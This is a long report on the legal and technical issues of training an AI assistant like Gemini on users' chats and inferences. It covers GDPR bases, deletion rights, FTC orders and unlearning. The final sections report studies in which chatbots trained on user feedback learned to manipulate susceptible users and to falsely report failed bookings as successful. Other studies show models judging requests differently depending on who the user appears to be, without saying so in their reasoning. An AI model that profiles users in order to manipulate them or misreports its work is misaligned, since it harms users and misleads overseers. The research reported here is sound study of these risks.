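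- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant too.

The Board expects developers to document how they chose and filtered the data, and how the model withstood attacks such as extraction and membership inference.

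This approach is better because it makes the legal answer depend on what the model can reveal. It is also demanding, because a test for copied phrases could miss facts the model learned from reworded summaries. On a strict reading of the Board's tests, even a model that reveals data about only a few people also counts as personal data.

According to the case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, the judgment explicitly confirms a "relative" approach, in which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. Google holds the training data and the accounts, so it knows what to look for in its own model. A hospital that rents the model may have no realistic way to extract Dana's details from it. A court could therefore hold that the same weights are personal data for Google but not for the hospital.

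California settled the point with AB 1008, in force since January 2025, which states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This avoids Hamburg's argument about fragments, because the test is what the model can output. But "capable" is easy to satisfy, and the law doesn't specify how hard someone may have to try to get the information out. A model that produces Dana's diagnosis once in a million attempts is capable of outputting it, and so is one that merely guesses it correctly.

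### What permits the training

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, for anything it does with personal data. Google mainly relies on three of them for Gemini, depending on the purpose.

| What Google does | Basis it cites in the EU and UK |
|---|---|
| Answers Dana's request with data from apps she connected | Contract with Dana |
| Uses other people's data to answer, for example to summarise an email from a named contact | Legitimate interests |
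| Uses chats to improve and train models | Legitimate interests |
| Personalises answers through the Memory feature | Consent |
| Uses voice and video recordings to improve its services | Consent |

Google therefore asks for Dana's consent before it remembers things for her own benefit, but not before it trains a model that everyone will use. She can withdraw her consent to Memory at any time, but the training continues unless she turns off Keep Activity, which also disconnects Gmail. Google leaves recordings of her voice out of training unless she opts in, although it treats transcripts of those conversations like her written chats.

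Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis, but a company must pass three tests to use it. The first is that its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board's opinion gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, so Google should pass this test easily.

The processing must also be necessary, meaning the company can't reasonably achieve the same result as effectively in a less intrusive way. Google's case is weaker than it looks on this point, because Google has not shown that invented mailboxes and paid volunteers would work much worse. Regulators applying the necessity test have a reason to ask for that comparison.

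Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Much depends on what those people can reasonably expect. The Board considers whether the data was public, how the person is connected to the company, and where the data came from. A company can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as replacing names or letting people object before training starts.

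In the best-known court decision on this balance, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court, ruling in urgent proceedings, gave weight to Meta's removal of some identifying details and to users' chance to opt out. It also held that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive facts about other people in those posts takes effect only when the person affected asks for removal. The judgment gives Google much less help with private mailboxes, because anyone could already read the posts Meta used.

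California doesn't require a legal basis of this kind. A business has to disclose its purposes, use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes, and give notice before using it for an incompatible one. Consumers can opt out of the sale of their information, but training a company's own model isn't a sale. Disclosed training is therefore lawful by default, so the wording of Google's help page matters more in California than in Europe.

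### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information a company holds would not be personal merely because someone else could identify the person. It also wanted to recognise AI development as a potential legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that companies would still have had to show necessity, balance the interests, and offer an unconditional right to object.

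The new definition met strong resistance, although it would probably not have moved much processing outside the law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, because it seemed to follow the Court's recent rulings. Regulators were more worried, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states had opposed the change since February 2026. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of their comments, France welcomed keeping the current definition as the Court of Justice interprets it in its latest case law. That case law includes *EDPS v SRB*, so the relative approach still applies under the current definition.

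The clause on AI changed more between drafts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a draft of 21 May had deleted the legitimate-interest basis for AI, while Tar and Newman (2026) reported that the same draft had added language suggesting AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. Both may be right if the draft replaced a separate rule with a softer statement. By September, a leaked draft had restored the rule as Article 88bis, and teachers' unions objected to it in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

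On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position, as it announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out what the text contains:

- **The definition of personal data stays as it is.** A new Article 25a adds that coded data is not personal for a third party that can't identify the person. It becomes personal again if that party passes it to someone who can. A contractor that processes data on another company's behalf always remains under the GDPR.
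- **AI developers may rely on legitimate interests.** Article 88bis covers both developing and running an AI system, without consent. The balancing test remains, and so does the GDPR's existing right to object.
- **Sensitive data gets a narrow exception.** It may be in training data only incidentally, as a residue, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

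The Council's main reasons are economic. White quotes Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council's presidency, as saying the measures "will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Another argument is legal certainty. Cornelißen points out that developers already rely on legitimate interests, though whether they may do so is disputed, and that the new article would settle the dispute.

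The privacy group noyb opposes the agreement. In its statement *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the agreement "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group objects that companies would not need consent, that the rule would cover people who were never their customers, and that it would reach chats and posts from decades ago. It argues that the Council's safeguards merely restate duties that already apply to all processing. It also expects the gains to go mostly to large American companies, since few European ones hold comparable data. Latvia had raised a more technical objection in comments to the Council of the EU, arguing that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

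Noyb overstates its case when it describes processing for AI as "automatically" lawful, because a company would still have to balance its interest against people's rights. But Noyb is right about the safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, while the Council refers to the ordinary right, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation and sometimes lets the company refuse. The change would be modest for Google, which already cites legitimate interests. It would mainly help Google's lawyers respond to anyone who disputes that basis.

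The exception for sensitive data could matter more, but it fits inferences badly. A diagnosis that happens to be in an email is left in the data incidentally. But a model that reads about an appointment and writes "the user seems to be a cancer patient" has produced new health data, and Google has chosen to train on text that it calls inferences. A court might accept that Google didn't set out to collect data about illnesses, or it might equally hold that data generated by a company's own system can't be incidental.

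None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Parliament had planned to adopt its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, but that timetable now looks doubtful. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's groups as still far apart, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. In November, a broad coalition urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations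 had paused because of disputes inside its largest group, the European People's Party.

### What earlier users agreed to

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. "Specific" means that consent to one purpose doesn't cover another. Google's October 2026 change to its advertising policy shows how easily a connected mailbox can be used for new purposes.

Suppose Dana connected Gmail to Google Search early in 2026 to get more useful answers. At the time, Google's policy was not to use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise advertising. Sood explains that Google still doesn't do this by default, but that the policy now has an exception for users who explicitly connect this content to a Google service that offers personalised advertising. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, also treats the update as a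 sign that Google will start using this data for advertisements. Dana explicitly chose to connect her mailbox, but she can't have made an informed decision about advertising, because the exception didn't exist yet.

In Google's defence, it doesn't scan every inbox for advertising, and Sood notes that it doesn't give advertisers a user's name or email address without permission. Users can disconnect Gmail and Photos from Search or turn off personalised recommendations. But the arrangement has already changed by the time they opt out, and data saved in their Search history may remain after they disconnect the app or delete the original email.

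It is also hard for a user to tell which promise applies. In August 2026, Google said that it did not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and would "clearly communicate" any change. Sood's examples of the October policy concern Google Search. Someone who connected the same mailbox to both products could therefore have felt they were making one decision but ended up with two different rules for the same emails.

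In the EU, a new sentence in a privacy policy would almost certainly not be enough. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise advertising without their consent, and that legitimate interests could not replace that consent. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to get consent before combining personal data from Search with data from its other services. Earlier users would have to agree again, with a real option to refuse. American law is looser, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to permit new uses of old data could be unfair or deceptive.

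Training raises the same problem less visibly. Woodward's launch announcement didn't mention training on inferences, but Google's current help page does. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for this training, so it doesn't need new consent each time the description changes. It does need users to expect how it uses their data, and a user who read only the announcement would have had little reason to expect training on inferences about their health.

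### The people who wrote the emails

Dana's consent, however it is worded, doesn't cover her sister Ruth, who emailed Dana to say she wasn't drinking wine until the autumn. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so Dana can read the email, keep it and discuss it with anyone she likes. The exemption doesn't extend to a company that processes the email for her.

Google has neither a contract with Ruth for this purpose nor her consent, which leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. That basis seems right for answering Dana's question, because people who write to a Gmail address can expect Google's software to handle the message, and Dana has a good reason to want help with it. Training is harder to justify because Ruth gains little from it, she asked for confidentiality, and nothing in her dealings with Dana would lead her to expect a company to use her probable pregnancy to improve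 a product. Under the Board's factors, the private nature of the information and Ruth's lack of a relevant connection to Google ought to weigh heavily against training.

The pregnancy is also health data, so Google would need an exception for sensitive data as well as legitimate interests. The obvious exception is explicit consent, which only Ruth can give. Under the Cologne court's solution, the ban on processing sensitive data applies only after she asks for removal. That would help Google if other courts extended it from public posts to private mail. The Council's exception would also help if a generated inference can count as incidental.

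Google's best answer is that its filters remove anything that identifies Ruth before training starts. If that is true, the text is no longer personal data, and privacy law no longer applies to training on it. But before the text becomes anonymous, Gemini has to infer the pregnancy, and Google has to store and filter the conversation. Each of these steps uses Ruth's personal data and needs its own legal basis.

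The GDPR does give people in Ruth's position some rights. A company that obtains someone's data from another source normally has to inform them, usually within a month. It can publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, as it surely would for everyone who has written to a Gmail user. Google also offers a form for objecting to its use of personal data, but to object in this case, Ruth would need to know that Dana had asked Gemini where to have dinner.

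## Whether deletion reaches derived data and trained models

Dana knows what she asked Gemini, so she can at least try to undo it. Suppose she deletes the email about her oncology appointment a month after asking when to leave home. By then, other copies of the email's contents may exist.

| Copy | After Dana deletes the email | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The email in Gmail | Google deletes it | Dana |
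| The saved chat, including any summary and thinking steps | Stays | Dana, or Google automatically after 18 months by default |
| Details that Gemini passed to another service, such as Maps | Stay | That service, under its own policy |
| A copy that human reviewers have seen | Stays for up to three years | Google |
| A training example made from the chat | Presumably stays | Google |
| A model trained on the example | Unchanged | Google, by retraining or retiring it |
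| A model trained on that model's outputs | Unchanged | Whoever trained it |

Google says that disconnecting an app or deleting something in it doesn't remove anything from saved Gemini activity. For the Search version, Google also says it can still train models on the remaining history. So if Dana deleted the email, Google could still train on a summary of it without breaking its terms. If Gemini's Memory feature is on, Gemini can also keep using the chat to personalise her answers.

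She can prevent this by deleting the chat too, if she remembers that it exists. But that doesn't remove a copy that reviewers have already seen, because Google has disconnected it from her account to hide her identity from them.

Turning off Keep Activity affects only future chats. Google's notice gives retention periods for chats and reviewed copies but none for training examples or models. Dana therefore loses control over a chat once a reviewer has read it or Google has trained on it.

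### Rights to erasure and objection

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. The right covers all personal data about someone, including data the company produced itself. In the EU, Dana can therefore ask Google to erase both the line "Dana has cancer" and the email it was derived from.

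She can also object to the training for reasons specific to her situation, and Google must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override hers. A patient whose diagnosis is in a training set has a strong case. If her objection succeeds, she can have the data erased.

The reviewed copy is harder to reach with an erasure request. Under Article 11, a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to act on an erasure request unless the person supplies information that identifies the data. Dana could send Google the wording of her email and ask it to search the reviewed chats. That would work if Google had kept the wording, but not if it had kept only a loose summary.

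It is unclear whether erasure extends to a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that machine learning researchers often assume it does, while lawyers still debate the point. The answer depends partly on whether the model itself counts as personal data. Destroying a model at one person's request would be extreme, because the model also learned from thousands of other people or more. However, the European Data Protection Board says regulators can order a model erased if its developer trained it unlawfully.

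California's deletion right is narrower, because under the CCPA it covers only personal information that a business has "collected from the consumer". Gemini produced the inference about cancer, so Google didn't collect it from Dana, and on the plain wording she can't make Google delete it. The right to know what a business holds has no such limit, so the Attorney General could conclude that businesses must disclose inferences. A Californian could find out that a company has listed her as a cancer patient but have no clear right to have the entry deleted.

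Bogen and colleagues read the position more generously and suggest people may expect a company to delete stored inferences too. That would be a sensible rule, but it conflicts with the statute's wording. Excerpts are an easier case because copying Dana's words doesn't change where Google got them. Even then, the law lets a business keep information for internal uses that fit the consumer's reasonable expectations, and Google could argue that training is such a use.

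Since Google lets users delete whole chats, inferences included, the gap in California's law matters mostly for reviewed copies, training sets and models.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set separate deadlines for three kinds of material:

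- **Photos and videos.** Everalbum had 30 days to delete those of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- **Face embeddings.** These are numbers derived from an image of a face. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them for every user who hadn't expressly agreed to their creation.
- **"Affected Work Product".** The order defined this as models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy them.

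The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order is a useful precedent for inferences because a face embedding is derived data, and deleting only the photos would not have been enough. Read literally, the words "in part" cover even a model that learned from one user's photo among millions, since they set no minimum.

In 2022, the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data.

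The 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used broader language. Rite Aid's facial recognition system for spotting suspected shoplifters had produced thousands of false matches. The FTC required the company to delete the images and "any algorithms or other products" developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. In a similar order about an AI assistant, "other products" could plausibly include a dataset of summaries.

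These orders followed allegations of unlawful conduct, so they wouldn't help someone who agreed to training and then changed her mind. The FTC also seems less keen on them now. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The order bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was seen as one of "the more extreme measures", although all options remained available, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026).

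Clarifai told the FTC in April that it had deleted about three million photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The episode shows that a company can trace and delete models built on a particular batch of data, but Clarifai did so twelve years after it received the photos.

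Other recent decisions are consistent with Meador's remarks. According to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, a 2026 order against the location data company Kochava does not tie deletion deadlines to a business purpose or expressly ban keeping data indefinitely. The FTC also withdrew a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) treats the withdrawal as a sign of a lighter approach to AI.

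### Retraining all or part of a model

Deleting Dana's email from a database is easy because the record has a known location. Training a model on the email slightly changes a huge number of weights that other examples also shape, so the email has no such location in the model. Trying to reverse these changes is called unlearning. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between methods that remove an example's influence from the weights and methods that only suppress certain outputs.

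The surest way to remove an example is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. For the largest models, this is usually too expensive for one request, though a developer could handle many requests in one run. If an assistant's developer used conversations only in post-training, it could spend less by going back to the pre-trained model and repeating only the later stages without the deleted records. Developers also replace their models regularly and can leave those records out of each new one.

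*Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed to retrain after a deletion. The developer first splits the training data into separate shards and trains a model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and the system combines their answers to produce an output. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, starting from a version saved before the record was introduced.

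Suppose that there are 20 equal shards. If Google had trained on Dana's email once, deleting it would mean retraining one model, or 5% of the total. But suppose Google trained on ten records derived from the email and placed them at random. Each record has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so the expected number of shards that contain at least one is

$$20\times(1-0.95^{10})\approx 8.$$

Deleting one email now means retraining about 40% of the system. Training on derived data has made that share eight times as large.

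Putting all of a user's data in the same shard means that one user's deletion request affects only one shard. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes a related strategy of grouping the records that people are most likely to delete. But grouping stops helping when many people make requests. If 100 users ask for deletion in the same month and their shards are random, the expected number of affected shards is $20\times(1-0.95^{100})$, or 19.9 out of 20. A service with millions of users would have to retrain nearly everything each month.

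More shards would help with this, but a system with N shards takes about N times as much compute to run because every model has to answer, according to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024). The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the combined answers get worse as each model learns from less data, and it considers the method not very practical for large language models. Repeating post-training on a schedule looks simpler for a large assistant.

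### Approximate unlearning

Most unlearning methods for language models skip retraining and adjust the finished model. One common method minimises

$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the unwanted examples and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on examples of what the model should still know. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Other methods train it to be as uncertain as possible about that text, or disrupt its internal activity when it reads it.

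These methods can look very successful. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. When they trained it for uncertainty, it answered 80% of the wanted problems correctly but only 1.3% of the unwanted ones. Disrupting its internal activity instead was less effective, with scores of 62% and 6.8%.

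The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the unwanted material, and the lost abilities quickly returned. They also tested an idealised version of unlearning, in which they trained the original model to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted material, until the two gave almost identical outputs. The imitator still relearned the material much faster than the other model learned it. Its weights evidently kept some trace of the material that didn't show in its outputs. An auditor who asks a model about Dana and gets no answer therefore can't conclude that her data has gone.

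These experiments removed whole abilities, not single records. In one, the unwanted material was Korean text, which made up half of the training data. The results may differ for one person's diagnosis, and someone who could fine-tune a model on Dana's records would already have them. Still, Borkar and colleagues found that training on other people's email addresses could make a model reproduce an address it had not reproduced before. Later training might unintentionally revive a suppressed fact in the same way.

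Bogen and colleagues warn that unlearning one set of facts can also change a model's answers on seemingly unrelated subjects, in ways that are hard to predict.

### Models trained on other models

Developers often train a smaller or newer model to imitate an existing one, which is called distillation. If the older model has stored something about Dana, the newer one could learn it. Mitchell and colleagues showed that this is possible in an audit where a model trained only on synthetic emails could sometimes complete canaries planted in the original data.

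Removal can carry over as well. When Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a new one that started from random weights, the new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly. In some cases it was almost as resistant as a model trained without the unwanted data. This costs a lot of computing power, so they also tested a compromise. They partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights, $\theta$, with random noise $N$,

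$$\theta_{\text{scrambled}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

and then trained the damaged model to imitate its undamaged version. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and a larger $\alpha$ erases more of the old weights but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. No company would spend that much on one person's email, but it might do so once for all the requests it had received.

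If Google unlearns Dana's data before distilling the result into a new model, the removal has a good chance of carrying over. If it distils first, the smaller model keeps whatever it learned, and Google has to apply unlearning to both models. A company that trained its own model on Gemini's answers wouldn't know about Dana's deletion request.

Distillation also depends on the quality of the unlearned model. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling a model that had unlearned by the crude method of raising the loss on unwanted text led to weak forgetting and a substantial loss of general knowledge. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a model away from unwanted material as it generates text, and can then train the original model to behave that way without them. However, that training starts from the old weights, where Lee and colleagues found that unwanted abilities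 survive.

### Filters and what removal leaves behind

A developer can also block certain outputs without changing the model. This is quick and cheap, and it may satisfy some legal duties. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU without requiring it to delete the underlying information. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter may need to keep the information it is supposed to hide. To stop Gemini from mentioning Dana's cancer, Google might have to store a rule that links her to cancer. A general rule against stating private people's diagnoses would avoid that, but it would also block some legitimate answers.

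Even completely removing a person's data wouldn't stop a model from reaching the same conclusion about them again. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data that still infers the person's health from facts in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. They also mention CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, Google could delete everything from Dana's account and still have her diagnosis in a chat with Priya, the colleague she asked to find cover for her class.

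### Tracking where derived data came from

These methods work only if the developer can find the records. Bogen and colleagues note that training sets are generally not organised by the user each example came from. Derived data is even harder to find because a summary may share no words with its source.

A developer could solve much of this by labeling each derived record when the assistant creates it. The label would identify the account, the source emails and any later records made from this one, and the developer would log which training runs used the record. When Dana deleted her email, software could follow the labels and exclude every record derived from it from the next run.

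Letting users delete reviewed chats conflicts with disconnecting those chats from their accounts. One compromise is to replace the account name with a code and keep the key in a separate system that reviewers can't open. The reviewed copy would still be Dana's personal data, and Google would have legal duties for it, but she could have it deleted.

The developer would also need a rule for summaries with several sources. Gemini might draw on ten emails to plan a trip, and Dana might delete only one of them. Dropping the whole summary would be simplest and safest, and the developer would lose one training example.

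A label on a piece of data can't establish whose data it is. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos in which the person is only in the background. The summary that mentions Ruth's pregnancy raises the same problem, because its label would lead to Dana's account.

### Whether one summary is too small to matter

A developer can reply that this effort is disproportionate because one summary among billions of texts barely changes a large model. Banaei and colleagues' results support this in typical cases, since their attack rarely identified a document that a model had seen only once.

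But OpenAI's models memorised redacted codes after only a few repetitions, so someone with an unusual name and a year of similar summaries could be at much greater risk than the average user. The training example also remains a stored record about Dana, whether or not any model learned from it.

A test on invented users could settle whether the developer's claim is true. If it is, membership tests and direct questions to the model should barely distinguish users whose summaries were used in training from users whose summaries were left out. This should hold for the most exposed 1% of users as well as for the average user, even after further fine-tuning. A developer that relies on unlearning could run the same comparison after the deletion.

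Differential privacy could replace part of this test. With a small $\varepsilon$ for each user, the model is already close to one that never saw Dana's account, so some researchers argue that unlearning is unnecessary.

If the developer is right, leaving Dana's summaries out of the next training run would barely reduce the next model's quality. So the argument may justify not retraining an existing model for one person, but it doesn't justify keeping her records to train the next model. It also applies only to one request at a time. If a million users asked for deletion, their data could have a large combined effect on the model even if no single person's did.

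## Whether models trained on inferences learn to profile and influence users

Training on Gemini users' conversations could teach the model to profile people by inferring their traits, interests, health or finances, even if masking, filtering and deletion kept every fact about those users from leaking. *Language Models Model Us* argues that this skill would help a badly aligned model manipulate people, because keeping up a deception requires a good understanding of what the listener believes.

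Training on inferences can make an assistant more manipulative through profiling only if four things are true: the training improves the model's inferences about users, the model uses those inferences when it answers, something rewards it for using them against the user, and personal information makes it more persuasive. Researchers have tested these claims separately, mostly with invented users.

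### Practice at reading people

Language models can already guess personal details well without special training. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training adds. It used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 users and write their chat histories. These users rarely say what they like. For instance, one might ask for help with an email that happens to show what they eat.

The researchers then trained a small open model with four billion parameters, mainly by reinforcement learning, on 18,000 questions. Most of the questions offered four sensible answers, only one of which suited the particular user. None of the users in the training questions appeared in the test.

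| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, without this training | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Small model, reading the whole chat history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Small model, reading only its own notes | 55.2% | 60.7% |

So a small model learned to read strangers better than a leading model of the time. The version that did best never saw the whole history at once. It read one chunk $C_i$ at a time and rewrote its notes $M$ after each,

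$$M_i=f(C_i,M_{i-1}),$$

then answered the question from the final notes, which could hold about 2,000 tokens. It wrote the notes before seeing the question, so training rewarded it for guessing which facts about a person would be useful later. One set of notes recorded an interest in cooking, a liking for photography and a mild pollen allergy.

Because GPT-5 wrote all the histories, they may contain patterns that real ones don't. The model also learned something about the format of the test, since a version trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1% worse on free answers. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy at inferring preferences from 65.0% to 75.0% on one benchmark, but only from 85.9% to 86.4% on one based on Amazon data.

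Across the OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested without such training, accuracy was 48.9% when a user's preference fitted a stereotype, 33.0% when it went against one, and only 17.5% when the model had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. Woodward's father at the golf course and Venkatachary's heavy metal tickets are examples of this last kind of error. Google has good reason to fix these errors, but doing so makes Gemini better at profiling users.

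Some researchers already train models on inferences about users. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model condensed people's chat histories into descriptions of their interests and style, and the researchers trained reward models on those descriptions. In *HumanLM* (2026), Wu, Choi and colleagues trained models to simulate particular users, including their beliefs and emotions.

The inferences in Gemini's saved activity probably teach a model less. A model learns little from imitating all its own past conclusions, good and bad. It improves when someone judges or corrects those conclusions, for example when a user gives a steakhouse recommendation a "thumbs down" or a reviewer writes a better answer. Google collects both kinds of feedback, so some improvement seems likely, but the company hasn't published a measurement.

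### The user inside the model

An assistant can treat Dana differently without writing anything down about her. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open chatbot. Viegas (2024), a member of the team, reported in a talk an accuracy of 97% for socioeconomic status.

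Viegas also questioned whether such probes detect a model's beliefs about the user or only particular words. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it may have detected only the word "Rolls-Royce". *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found a case where this doubt was justified. A model's internal activity sorted written profiles into neat groups, but the groups followed the profiles' wording and matched 1,500 users' real tastes in romance, crime and action no better than chance.

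A stronger test is to change the chatbot's supposed belief about the user and see whether its answers change. Chen and colleagues did this with a dashboard that shows the chatbot's four estimates about the user and lets the user edit them. Editing the estimates changes the chatbot's replies.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, took the idea further. They showed real conversations to three open models and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits such as income, politics, mood and intentions. They then trained a matrix $A$ to compress the model's internal state $h$ into 128 numbers, and a matrix $B$ to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation:

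$$v=Ah,\qquad h'_{\text{copy}}=h_{\text{copy}}+Bv.$$

Training adjusted $A$ and $B$ until the copy gave much the same answers about the user as the original. The researchers could then edit $v$. On Meta's Llama 3.1, these edits changed the targeted belief 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size.

These beliefs affect whether a model helps the user, as well as its tone. When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's estimate of the user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, its refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

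In these experiments, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues count the dashboard among the earlier work that relied on artificial cues, so its accuracy on real users may be well below 97%.

Larger commercial models also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The average effects were small, and the identities were real public figures or invented strangers, not people with connected mailboxes. The models seldom mentioned the user's identity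 in their reasoning. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases but still behaved differently. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has profiled someone.

None of these studies compared a model trained on inferences with one that wasn't. The models had learned to represent their users through ordinary training, and training on inferences about users would presumably make those representations more accurate.

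### When training rewards approval

A model could know a great deal about a user and use it only to help them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training rewards users' approval rather than help. They had an open Llama model talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down, then trained it to produce more of the best-rated replies and fewer of the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process.

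In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it about urges such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them to act on these urges. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice. It identified the 2% using background text that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held with other cues.

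A simple calculation shows why better profiling makes this worse. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. Encouraging everyone would be a bad strategy, since 98% of users would object. If the model can pick out a share $t$ of the susceptible users while wrongly picking a share $f$ of the others, targeting pays when

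$$0.02\,t>0.98\,f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{t}{f}>49.$$

A model that finds 60% of susceptible users and misjudges 2% of the rest would lose reward by manipulating the users it judged susceptible. If it misjudged only 1%, it would gain reward. More accurate judgments about users can therefore make manipulation worthwhile even when the reward scheme stays the same. A mailbox or a page of memories would usually contain better clues about who is susceptible than a single conversation.

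Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. In another setting, a chatbot that had to book tickets with a faulty tool learned to falsely tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of training, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity failed to distinguish the original model from the one that targeted 2% of users.

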